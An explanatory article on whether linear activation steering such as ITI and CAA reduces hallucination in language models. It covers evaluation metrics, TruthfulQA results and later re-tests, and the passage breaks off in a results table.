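# Whether linear activation steering can reduce hallucination in language models, and what nonlinear alternatives exist

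## What is activation steering, and what counts as reducing hallucination?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. In the most common version, an engineer picks a property, such as truthfulness, finds a list of numbers to represent it, and adds that list to the model's internal state at each step of writing. Researchers have used the technique to shift a model's tone and political slant, change when it refuses requests, and reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things as fact.

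It is hard to establish whether activation steering reduces hallucination, partly because "reducing hallucination" can mean either that a model gets more answers right or that it answers fewer questions. The simplest form of steering adds one fixed vector to the model's activations, which makes the same change whatever the input. A growing set of methods instead uses several vectors, a strength that varies, or a nonlinear map.

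### Inside a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model is a transformer, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard architecture behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

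*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer.

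Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. An attention head computes a weight for each position in the text so far, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the current token's vector. The feed-forward network uses only that vector as input and adds its own result. The vector is therefore a running total, called the residual stream. If h₀ is the token's initial vector, its state after layer ℓ is h₀ plus the outputs of all the heads and feed-forward networks up to that point. After the last layer, a final matrix (the "unembedding") turns the total into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

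The residual stream is also the only channel through which components in different layers, or at different tokens, pass information to one another, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. That makes it an obvious place to intervene. Anything added to the total at layer 15 changes what every later layer reads, and attention heads in those layers also read the altered total when the model processes later tokens.

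Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, break steering into three steps: choose a concept, compute a vector that captures its direction in activation space, and add the vector at chosen layers during generation. In symbols, the edit replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction and α a number that sets the strength. When v and α stay the same for every activation treated, the edit is linear steering. A close relative removes the direction instead: with v scaled to length one, h′ = h − (h·v)v, which deletes whatever part of h lies along v. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's weights, and prompting changes its input. A steering vector leaves both alone, so an engineer can switch it off and have the original model back.

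Activation steering cannot take back a token that the model has already produced. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) makes this point about methods that adjust token probabilities, and it also applies to steering. Once the model has written the wrong name, a better continuation may just be a fluent sentence about the wrong person.

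### Reading a property and changing it

The rationale for adding a vector is the linear representation hypothesis, whose best-known form, from 2022, holds that "neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space". The intuition goes back to word vectors from the early 2010s, in which the difference between "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman", as if one direction stood for gender wherever it occurred. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false, since models represent the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. According to Ostermann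 and colleagues, steering needs only approximate linear structure that is common and stable enough for an edit to have predictable effects.

Lee and colleagues want every such claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They also distinguish two claims that papers often conflate. The first, formation, is that a property has become readable from the activations. Researchers test this by training a probe, a small classifier that in the linear case predicts the property from w·h + b. The second, use, is that the model's later computation draws on that property to produce output. Probing can't establish this, so researchers must change the activation and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

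The gap matters for hallucination because a probe might predict wrong answers well by detecting how obscure the question is. Moving the activation along the probe's direction might then make the model process an obscure question as if it were familiar, without supplying the missing fact.

An activation can contain information in a form that adding a direction does not affect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested Gemma-2-2B on five families of one-token completions, such as sums and capital cities. At layer 15, a small nonlinear network could recover the right next token for more than 70% of prompts in every family, while the model's own unembedding matrix, applied at that layer, recovered it for none. Steering had no effect at that layer. It worked only in late layers, around layer 22, where the unembedding matrix could also recover the answer. Across 24 simpler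 two-answer families and five models, the unembedding matrix's accuracy predicted how far steering could move the output, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. These experiments tested single next tokens, not truthfulness.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) is more relevant here because its probe predicted whether the model's next answer would be correct. Its author tried seven ways of turning that signal into a steering direction, including using the probe's own weights and the difference between average activations on successful and unsuccessful answers. Steering changed the outputs, but none of the seven methods consistently improved success on held-out questions. A version trained with reinforcement learning did no better on 12 held-out tasks than a random direction of equal size. Twelve tasks is very few, so this is weak evidence that such directions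 never work, but it is a good reason not to treat a probe's accuracy as evidence that steering will work.

### Four kinds of hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. Work on summaries and search-based answers needs a slightly wider definition: a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. Most wrong answers still count under this definition. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedges were also a poor guide to which answers were wrong, since 36% of hedged answers were right.

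That definition covers errors with quite different causes. One kind of error repeats a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call this an imitative falsehood. People write the false answer so often that a model trained to imitate their text assigns it a high probability. The true answer may well be in the training text too.

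When a model fabricates a fact, by contrast, it has no stored answer to retrieve. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned a particular one can't infer it. Their analysis gives a rough lower bound on the error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts immediately after that training. A steering vector that is the same for every question can't supply the missing birthdays, so at best it could make the model say "I don't know".

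A model can also answer wrongly even though it has stored the correct answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found questions that a model answers correctly and consistently when prompted directly but gets wrong in a different setting. Steering can in principle help most with these errors, because the model already has the fact, and their steering experiments support this.

The remaining kind of hallucination is a claim that the supplied source doesn't support. In Huang's example, a passage names the former holder of an office, and the question asks who holds it now. A model that copies the name from the passage is faithful to its source but wrong. The successor's name is the correct answer, but the passage doesn't support it. An edit that pushes a model towards its source will therefore cause more factual errors whenever the source is out of date. Whether that edit is an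 improvement depends on whether the user wanted a summary of the source or a true answer.

A wrong answer, such as an incorrect date, could be a fabrication or a failure of recall, and a benchmark that only compares strings will count both the same way.

### Counting errors

Once a model is allowed to abstain, there is no single error rate. Huang defines three quantities, which apply to any set of questions:

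- Coverage, C, is the share of questions the model answers.
- Error among answered questions is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers.
- Error per question asked is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions. It equals coverage times error among answered.

A hypothetical model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong, and abstains on 10. Two steering edits produce the following results.

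| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Error among answered | Error per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 40 | 50 | 10 | 90% | 50/90 = 55.6% | 50% |
| Edit A | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50% | 20/50 = 40.0% | 20% |
| Edit B | 55 | 35 | 10 | 90% | 35/90 = 38.9% | 35% |

The two edits have practically equal error rates among answered questions, but Edit A has a much lower error rate per question. Neither rate alone shows that Edit A has made the model less informative. The model gives ten fewer right answers than before, and its error rate per question falls only because it leaves more questions unanswered. Edit B doesn't change the number of unanswered questions, and it turns at least 15 wrong answers into right ones. If all the originally right answers stayed right, Edit B's correction rate (the share of originally wrong answers that become right) is 15 out of 50, or 30%.

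Withholding answers can be useful, and Edit A does it better than chance. If it had withheld 40 of the 90 answers at random, the model would on average have kept about 22 right answers and 28 wrong ones, and error among answered questions would have stayed at 55.6%. Edit A kept 30 right and 20 wrong, so it has some ability to tell good answers from bad. But random withholding would still have cut error per question from 50% to 28%, so a fall in that figure means very little unless coverage is also reported.

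A plain accuracy score errs in the other direction. It ranks Edit A below the unsteered model, 30 against 40, because an abstention scores zero, the same as a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because most benchmarks grade this way, so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure.

The same contrast appears between real models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* scores as correct, incorrect or not attempted. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while the later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The share of all questions answered wrongly fell by 49 points, mostly because the newer model answered fewer questions. If it had answered the same 48% of questions with the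 older model's error rate on attempted questions, it would have been wrong on about 36% of all questions. The other ten points of the drop reflect better judgement about which questions to answer.

Some leaderboards use another denominator. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current benchmark of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including abstentions. By that measure, the unsteered model in the example scores 83%, Edit A 29% and Edit B 78%, so Edit B looks barely useful even though it recovered the most facts. The measure covers only how often a model answers when it should abstain. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, at 79%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

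### What the benchmarks can show

Much of the evidence on steering and truthfulness comes from TruthfulQA, which Lin and colleagues built to test whether models repeat common misconceptions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and kept 437 that it did not consistently get right, then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100% on truthfulness.

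For this reason they graded informativeness separately. The best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, while a human with internet access scored 94% and 87%. In the 100-question example, Edit A would raise truthfulness from 50% to 80%, and Edit B would raise it to 65%. But Edit A would lower the share of answers that are both true and informative from 40% to 30%, while Edit B would raise it to 55%, so Edit B ranks higher on the combined measure.

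Steering papers usually combine the two grades in a score written truth × info, but they compute it in different ways. Some count the answers that are both truthful and informative. Others multiply average truthfulness by average informativeness, which can give a very different number. Huang reports results for DoLa, a method that compares a model's early and late layers when choosing each token, on the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA. Truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, informativeness rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, and the share of answers that were both rose from 31.7% to 49.1%. Multiplying the averages instead gives 43.1% before and 52.1% after, a gain of 9 points rather than 17. The two results differ because nearly all the uninformative answers were truthful, as one would expect if they were refusals. Both scores rose even though the model gave more false answers.

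TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice form, which doesn't score generated text. The score is the probability the model assigns to the true reference answers, divided by the total it assigns to the true and false ones. A higher score after an edit shows that the edit shifted probability towards prewritten true answers. It doesn't show what the model would write on its own, and the model has no option to abstain.

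Small differences in TruthfulQA scores also call for caution because two outside checkers disagreed with 6–7% of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreement was the checkers' own error. They also intended the test for models that had not been tuned on its questions, and fitting a steering direction on TruthfulQA breaks that condition. Most importantly, the test covers misconceptions, so a better score is not evidence that a model has stopped inventing facts such as birthdays.

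TriviaQA is closer to plain recall. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built it to test reading comprehension, pairing each of about 95,000 questions from trivia and quiz-league websites with an average of six documents. Simhi and colleagues, like others who study stored knowledge, leave out the documents and ask only the questions. The answers are easy to grade automatically because they tend to be short names. In a sample of 200, about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles. TriviaQA is therefore a reasonable way to test whether steering helps a model recall facts it holds, provided someone first establishes which facts those are.

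The test is poorly suited to measuring honest abstention unless the scorer adds a category for it. Simhi and colleagues count any answer that differs from the reference as a hallucination, which, taken literally, includes "I don't know". The test also cannot measure faithfulness to a source, because the documents have been removed. Restoring them would not fully solve this problem. Joshi and colleagues found that the documents contained the answer for only 75–80% of the questions, and a model could still answer many of the rest correctly from memory, without support from the documents.

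## How is a truthfulness direction found and added, and what did it first achieve?

Two methods from 2023 are the usual reference points for steering a model towards the truth. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel et al., 2023) introduced ITI, which shifts the output of a few dozen attention heads and was developed on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) introduced CAA, which adds a vector to the residual stream at one layer. CAA was tested on Llama 2 Chat, from Meta's next generation of models, for seven behaviours including hallucination.

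### From examples to a direction

Both methods start with examples that differ in the property of interest. Li and colleagues took theirs from TruthfulQA itself, which has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers per question. This gave them 5,918 question-answer pairs labeled true or false. They ran LLaMA-7B on every pair and recorded each attention head's output at the last token, because the activation there can reflect the whole answer.

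Panickssery and colleagues built pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and the same two answer options, labeled "A" and "B", but one ends with the letter of the hallucinated option and the other with the letter of the accurate option. Only that final token differs, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever comes from the topic or the wording. GPT-4 wrote the 1,000 hallucination questions. One asks what evidence supports the role of the Marauder's Map, a magical object from the Harry Potter books, in bringing the United States into the First World War. The accurate option rejects the assumption, and the hallucinated option describes the map's "invaluable intelligence".

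There are three common ways to turn the recorded activations into a direction:

- The difference of means is the average activation on true examples minus the average on false ones.
- Probe weights are the vector w of a linear probe, w·h + b, trained to separate true from false examples.
- The first principal component is the direction along which the activations, or the differences between paired activations, vary most. It has no built-in sign, so an engineer still needs labels to tell which end is the true one.

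CAA uses a difference of means. For N question pairs at layer L, the vector is

v = (1/N) Σ [a_L(question, hallucinated letter) − a_L(question, accurate letter)]

where a_L is the activation at the letter. This v points towards hallucination, so reducing hallucination means subtracting it.

The difference of means and the probe weights can point in different directions. A probe is trained to separate the two groups, so it gives little weight to a noisy coordinate even if the groups' averages differ there. Li and colleagues compared several directions on LLaMA-7B, each at its own best strength. The unsteered model scored 30.5% on truth × info, compared with 31.2% for a random direction, 34.8% for the probe weights and 42.3% for the difference of means. Steering along the probe weights, the direction that best classified the examples, therefore produced only about a third of the gain from the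 difference of means.

### Where to add it, and how strongly

LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads, and most of them carry little information about truthfulness. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on each head and checked it on held-out pairs. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They ranked the heads by this accuracy and steered the top 48. For a steered head with output z, the edit is

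z′ = z + ασθ

Here θ is that head's direction, scaled to length one; σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ; and α is the strength. Multiplying by σ lets the same α work for all the heads, even though their outputs differ in size.

A matrix Q then maps each head's output into the residual stream, so the edit adds α Σ Qσθ at each layer, summed over that layer's steered heads. This sum doesn't depend on the input, so an engineer can compute it once and store it in the model as a bias, a constant that the layer always adds. ITI is therefore linear steering, even though it uses 48 directions.

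The choice of heads makes a large difference. When Li and colleagues steered every head, the best strength they found was 5, and truth × info reached 35.4%. Steering only the selected heads allowed a strength of 20 and gave the 42.3% above.

The main choice in CAA is which layer to steer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with multipliers of 1 and −1 and measured how much the model's answers to 50 held-out questions changed. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and, for most behaviours, at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. They used the same 50 questions to choose the layer and to report the multiple-choice results, which may slightly inflate those results.

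Nobody has a formula for the right strength, so researchers try a range of values. In ITI, truth × info first rises with strength and then falls as more answers become "I have no comment". In CAA, large multipliers degrade the text. Li and colleagues suggest a higher strength for users who are very wary of false answers and a lower one for users who also want helpful answers.

The same steering strength can also have very different effects on different questions. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) models steering as a fixed shift in the log-odds that an answer expresses some concept. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). A shift of 2 takes a probability of 1% to 7%, 50% to 88%, and 95% to 99%. Questions on which the language model is evenly split therefore change most, and a small increase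 in strength can suddenly change its answer. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the language model's actual probabilities, but the tests used yes-or-no questions about personas such as narcissism, not questions of fact.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an attention head's output has two numbers, averaging (2, 1) on true answers and (0, 1) on false answers. The difference of means is (2, 0), which gives the unit direction θ = (1, 0). If the standard deviation along that direction is σ = 0.5 and the strength is α = 4, the edit adds 4 × 0.5 × (1, 0) = (2, 0) to every activation.

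| | Before | After adding (2, 0) | After removing the component along θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average false answer | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Average true answer | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (0, 1) |
| A false answer unlike the average | (0.5, 3) | (2.5, 3) | (0, 3) |

The edit moves the average false activation exactly to where the average true one was. But it moves every activation by the same amount, regardless of where it started, so one that was already at (2, 1) overshoots to (4, 1), four standard deviations past the average for true answers. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes the same limitation in CAA, which can't account for how much of the behaviour the model already shows.

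Removing the component along θ would be worse here, because it moves every activation to zero on the first coordinate, where the false answers are. Reversing the sign of θ doesn't change the result, since (h·θ)θ is the same for θ and −θ. Removal only makes sense when zero along the direction corresponds to the desired behaviour.

The overshoot in ITI was much larger than in this example. If the true and false activations formed two bell curves of equal width, the best head's probe accuracy of 83.3% would put their averages about two standard deviations apart. The other heads separated the two groups less well. Yet the strength of 20 moves the activations in each selected head by 20 standard deviations. This pushes both groups in the same direction, far beyond the usual range for true answers, so ITI can't be working by moving false activations into that range. The model probably still works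 after such a large shift only because 976 of its 1,024 heads receive no direct edit.

### Editing one token or every token

An engineer also has to choose which tokens to steer, and the effects of that choice depend on how the model stores earlier computations. For every token, each layer computes a key and a value from the activation. The key helps determine how much weight attention heads at later tokens give that token, and the value is the information they take from it. The software keeps these keys and values in a cache so the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025, *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*).

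Suppose an engineer adds a vector after layer 15, but only at the last token of the prompt. The model predicts the first word of its answer from that token, so the edit can change that word directly. The layers above 15 also compute the token's keys and values from the altered activation, and these stay in the cache. Later tokens aren't edited, but the edit can still affect them because they attend to the altered cache entries and follow a first word that may be different. The cached entries for earlier prompt tokens don't change, because a token can't influence those before it.

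If the engineer instead steers every generated token, each new activation receives the vector in addition to the effects of earlier steered tokens. Belitsky and colleagues warn that these effects compound across layers and tokens, so a small change can grow until the text deteriorates. Huang points out that how long a single edit lasts depends on whether it can change a key or value that later steps use. An edit after the final layer can't, so it affects the rest of the answer only through the choice of the next word.

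ITI repeats its edit each time the model predicts a token, and CAA adds its vector at every position after the user's prompt. Recent evidence suggests that steering so many tokens may often be unnecessary. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared steering throughout the answer with steering only the last prompt token, or five tokens starting there. Across four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the short edits often kept much of the control over safety, sentiment, politeness and answer format, and they usually did less harm to accuracy on other tasks. In the formatting tests, the edit still affected how the model presented its final answer after reasoning. Zhu and Zhu did not test truthfulness, so although a single early edit might be enough to make a model reject a false premise in its opening words, their results don't show whether it would prevent factual errors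 later in a long answer, such as a wrong date.

Steering strengths are hard to compare between papers that steer different tokens. Zhu and Zhu derive how strong one edit must be to have roughly the same immediate effect on an attention head as weaker edits at several tokens. The required strength is the weaker strength times the total attention on all the steered tokens, divided by the attention on the single token. If four steered tokens receive equal attention, an edit to just one of them needs four times the strength. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used multipliers of up to 50 on a Gemma model when steering only the last prompt token or only the output tokens, but at most 5 when steering all prompt tokens and 3 when steering prompt and output together.

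### What ITI achieved on TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues first compared how accurately probes on LLaMA-7B's activations classified answers as true or false with how often the model wrote true answers. The probes' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher. They took this gap as a sign that the model contains correct information that it doesn't output. The comparison favors the probes, because they choose between two labels and would score about 50% by guessing.

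The researchers fitted directions on half of the TruthfulQA questions and evaluated the model on the other half, then swapped the halves. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 graded the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. ITI's truth × info score is the product of the two averages, so dividing it by average truthfulness gives average informativeness. They also measured cross-entropy on ordinary web text, which rises when a model gives less probability to the words that come next. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA that other groups had trained to follow instructions.

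| Model | Truthful | Truth × info | Informative (derived) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 45.1% | 30.5% → 42.3% | 97% → 94% | 2.16 → 2.41 |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 99% → 98% | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 93% → 84% | 2.63 → 3.36 |

On LLaMA-7B, the share of truthful answers rose by 13.5 percentage points, or about 110 questions. Informativeness fell only slightly, so the gain didn't come mainly from the model declining to answer. The gain was spread across most question categories. Alpaca improved much more, again with almost no loss of informativeness.

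Vicuna's 88.6% truthfulness is less impressive than it looks. The share of uninformative answers more than doubled, from about 7% to 16%. Its cross-entropy also rose by 0.73, so the typical probability it assigned to the next word of ordinary text fell by about half, compared with a fall of about 22% for LLaMA-7B.

Putting example questions and answers in the prompt is simpler than ITI and worked better on the same data. When Li and colleagues limited every method to 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, LLaMA-7B scored 43.5% on truth × info with ITI and 49.5% with the examples in the prompt. Using both gave 51.4%, so steering improved on prompting alone by only about two points.

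Multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 28.8% in the main test and from 25.7% to 25.9% in the test with 5% of the questions. ITI changed what the model wrote much more than how it ranked prewritten answers.

### Misconceptions and missing facts

Li and colleagues stress that they aimed to avoid common misconceptions, and that TruthfulQA doesn't cover truth in general. Adding a constant vector that steers the model away from popular but dubious claims could therefore improve its score without helping it retrieve any particular fact. A fitted direction will include anything that separates the true reference answers from the false ones, which may include a sceptical tone when the questions are about misconceptions. Lin and colleagues also caution that a strong score doesn't imply truthfulness in a specialised domain.

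Li and colleagues also tested their TruthfulQA directions on three other datasets, without refitting or retuning anything. These were TriviaQA, Natural Questions (a set of real Google queries) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects). For the first two, GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer to each question. The researchers then checked whether LLaMA-7B gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one, rather than having it write its own answer.

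Accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (where chance is 50%), and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These gains suggest that the direction's benefit is not limited to TruthfulQA. They are weak evidence that the direction reduces fabrication, because the model only had to rank answers supplied to it.

### What CAA achieved, and the 2026 re-test

On multiple-choice questions, CAA's hallucination vector could raise or lower the probability that a model gave to the hallucinated option. For Llama 2 13B Chat, this probability averaged 0.54 without steering, 0.78 with the vector added, and 0.42 with it subtracted. An instruction to be accurate and think critically lowered it to 0.47. Combining the instruction with subtraction gave 0.42, the same as subtraction alone. Subtraction had a larger effect in the 7B model, where it lowered the probability from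 0.81 to 0.39.

The effect on free text was smaller. GPT-4 rated the 7B model's answers for hallucination on a ten-point scale, and the average fell from 3.28 to 2.60 with the vector subtracted and rose to 3.84 with it added. In one example, a user asked about the traditional filling for Mexican tacos made from the pages of old books. The model suggested shredded meat with the vector added, but with it subtracted, the model replied that tacos are not made from books.

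Subtraction also hurt performance on general knowledge questions. On a two-option version of MMLU, the 13B model's average probability for the right answer fell from 0.63 to 0.57. Guessing would give 0.50, so the model lost nearly half of its margin over chance. Panickssery and colleagues did not report the hallucination vector's effect on TruthfulQA, but subtracting their vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) raised the 13B model's score there by only 0.02.

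Gao, Peng and colleagues re-tested the published CAA directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (August 2026). They were concerned that a direction fitted on lettered options might partly encode the letters. On a separate set of questions about social norms, they fitted directions with the options labelled A, B and C, then reassigned the letters. Steering mostly continued to favour the old letter, even when it stood for a different answer. An ITI-style method behaved the same way in three models. On another dataset, however, the directions followed the meaning of the answers rather than the letters.

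When Gao and colleagues swapped the letters of the two options, the hallucination and refusal directions kept 94% to 110% of their multiple-choice effect, so the effect depended little on which letter marked which option. They then gave the models the published open-ended questions. Three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored 918 answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the median score. On a sample of 180 answers, these scores correlated at 0.93 with those of human raters who did not know which answers came from steered models.

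| Direction | Model | Change on multiple choice (log-likelihood) | Change in open-ended score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |

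A positive number means more of the named behaviour. The refusal direction had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but did not clearly change what the models wrote. Sycophancy rose in free text but not in the multiple-choice test. Only the hallucination direction had a positive effect in both kinds of test. Its average open-ended change across the two models was 1.60 points, nearly all of it from the 13B model. The 7B model's change was small enough to be chance, which fits the modest shift that Panickssery and colleagues had found in its free text.

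Adding the direction increases hallucination, which shows that it influences free text but not that subtracting it makes a model reliable. The scoring scale also limits what "hallucination" means here, with 0 for an accurate correction and 10 for confident fabrication or acceptance of a false premise. In the published examples of the questions used to find the vector, the claims are absurd, such as one about the Marauder's Map, and the accurate option always rejects them. The vector may therefore capture a tendency to contradict the user as much as a tendency to be accurate. That would help with book tacos, but a sincere question about an obscure person's birthday contains no false claim to reject.

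## Can a fixed direction turn a wrong answer into a right one?

A fixed direction can correct some wrong answers, but the clearest successes involve questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is worded differently. For wrong answers in general, correction rates range from zero to a few per cent.

### What a shared vector can contribute

Suppose a model gets two questions wrong: which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis), and what the national animal of Greenland is (the polar bear). Linear steering adds the same vector in both cases, so the vector can't carry either answer. Whatever makes one answer "Oasis" and the other "polar bear" has to come from the prompt and the model's weights. The case for correcting answers this way therefore depends on four claims:

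1. The vector supplies no facts, so any corrected answer was already in the model.
2. Models have often stored the right answer to questions they get wrong.
3. Activations differ in a consistent direction between right and wrong answers.
4. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model produce the stored answer.

Almost by definition, the vector supplies no facts, but that doesn't mean the model had stored every corrected answer. Shifting the activations in any direction can make a model change its guess, and some of the new guesses will be right, especially when only a few answers are plausible. A correction rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that the model is retrieving stored facts.

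### Facts that models store but don't recall

There is good evidence that models store many facts they fail to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. It counted the fact as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two in each direction (for example, asking for the band given the club and for the club given the band). Models had eight attempts at each test and passed if more than half of their gradable answers were right.

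GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking" (writing out intermediate reasoning first). Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. The definitions somewhat widen the gap between encoding and knowledge, because a fact counts as encoded after one success in context but as not known after a single failed question. Wikipedia facts are also more likely than most to be in a model's training data.

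The fact that a model can recover an answer by thinking doesn't show that a vector would work too, because thinking lets the model do different extra computation for each question. Some stored facts may be very hard to bring out. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model's internal scoring identifies the right answer perfectly, yet the model would hardly ever generate that answer, even over many samples.

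Recognising an answer is also easier than producing one. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but no worse when they could choose from a list. Multiple-choice gains are therefore weak evidence that steering helps a model produce the right answer itself. In *Steering When Necessary* (2025), ITI directions fitted on TruthfulQA raised the multiple-choice score of Llama 2 7B Chat from 49.5 to 56.5 on Natural Questions and from 61.2 to 66.5 on TriviaQA. Those gains fit the transfer results that Li and colleagues reported for the older LLaMA-7B, which also came from tests that supplied the right answer.

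### Detecting an error is not the same as controlling it

A probe can separate two kinds of activation perfectly and still give a useless steering direction. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) shows this by comparing two behaviours in Gemma 2-2B-it, a small chat model from Google.

Formatting was the easy case. When asked for JSON, a data format, the model always wrapped it in code-block markers. The researchers built a direction by subtracting the output weights for the marker from those for an opening brace. This direction distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it in layers 20–25 removed the markers from every test answer. None of 100 random directions of equal size had any effect.

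The hard case was questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A linear probe separated 50 of these questions from 50 real ones with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance.) But adding the difference between the two groups' mean activations made the model refuse less and fabricate more. The researchers also built a second detection direction from words that typically open a cautious or a confident answer. Removing this direction from the residual stream hardly changed the next word the model predicted.

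The two detection directions separated the groups almost perfectly, but they were nearly at right angles to each other. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, many directions can tell two groups apart, and later layers may not use the one a researcher fits. The samples were small. Norlandia also has no capital to recall, so the experiment tests whether a model refuses rather than whether it retrieves a fact. It does show that steering along a direction can fail even when that direction separates the groups almost perfectly.

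Experiments on reasoning errors gave similar results. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected corrupted values in the earlier steps of a problem. Removing the corrupted value cut the probe's detections from 96–100% of cases to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve in proportion. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested steering along a probe's direction for error propagation in written reasoning, with four random directions for comparison. The edit changed the model's behaviour in none of 726 cases of one type, and the probe's direction did no better than the random ones.

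### Seven models and no corrections

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on factual questions in *Detection Without Correction*. They asked seven models, ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 TriviaQA questions each, without the accompanying documents. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles.

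For each model, they trained linear probes to predict wrong answers from the residual stream at the last prompt token and at the first few tokens of the answer. They computed the difference between the mean activations for wrong and right answers at the best layer. They added this vector once, at the last prompt token, and let the model write its answer. They tried strengths of 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations in each direction.

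| Model | Parameters | TriviaQA accuracy | Probe AUC | Confidence AUC | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 12% | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0% |
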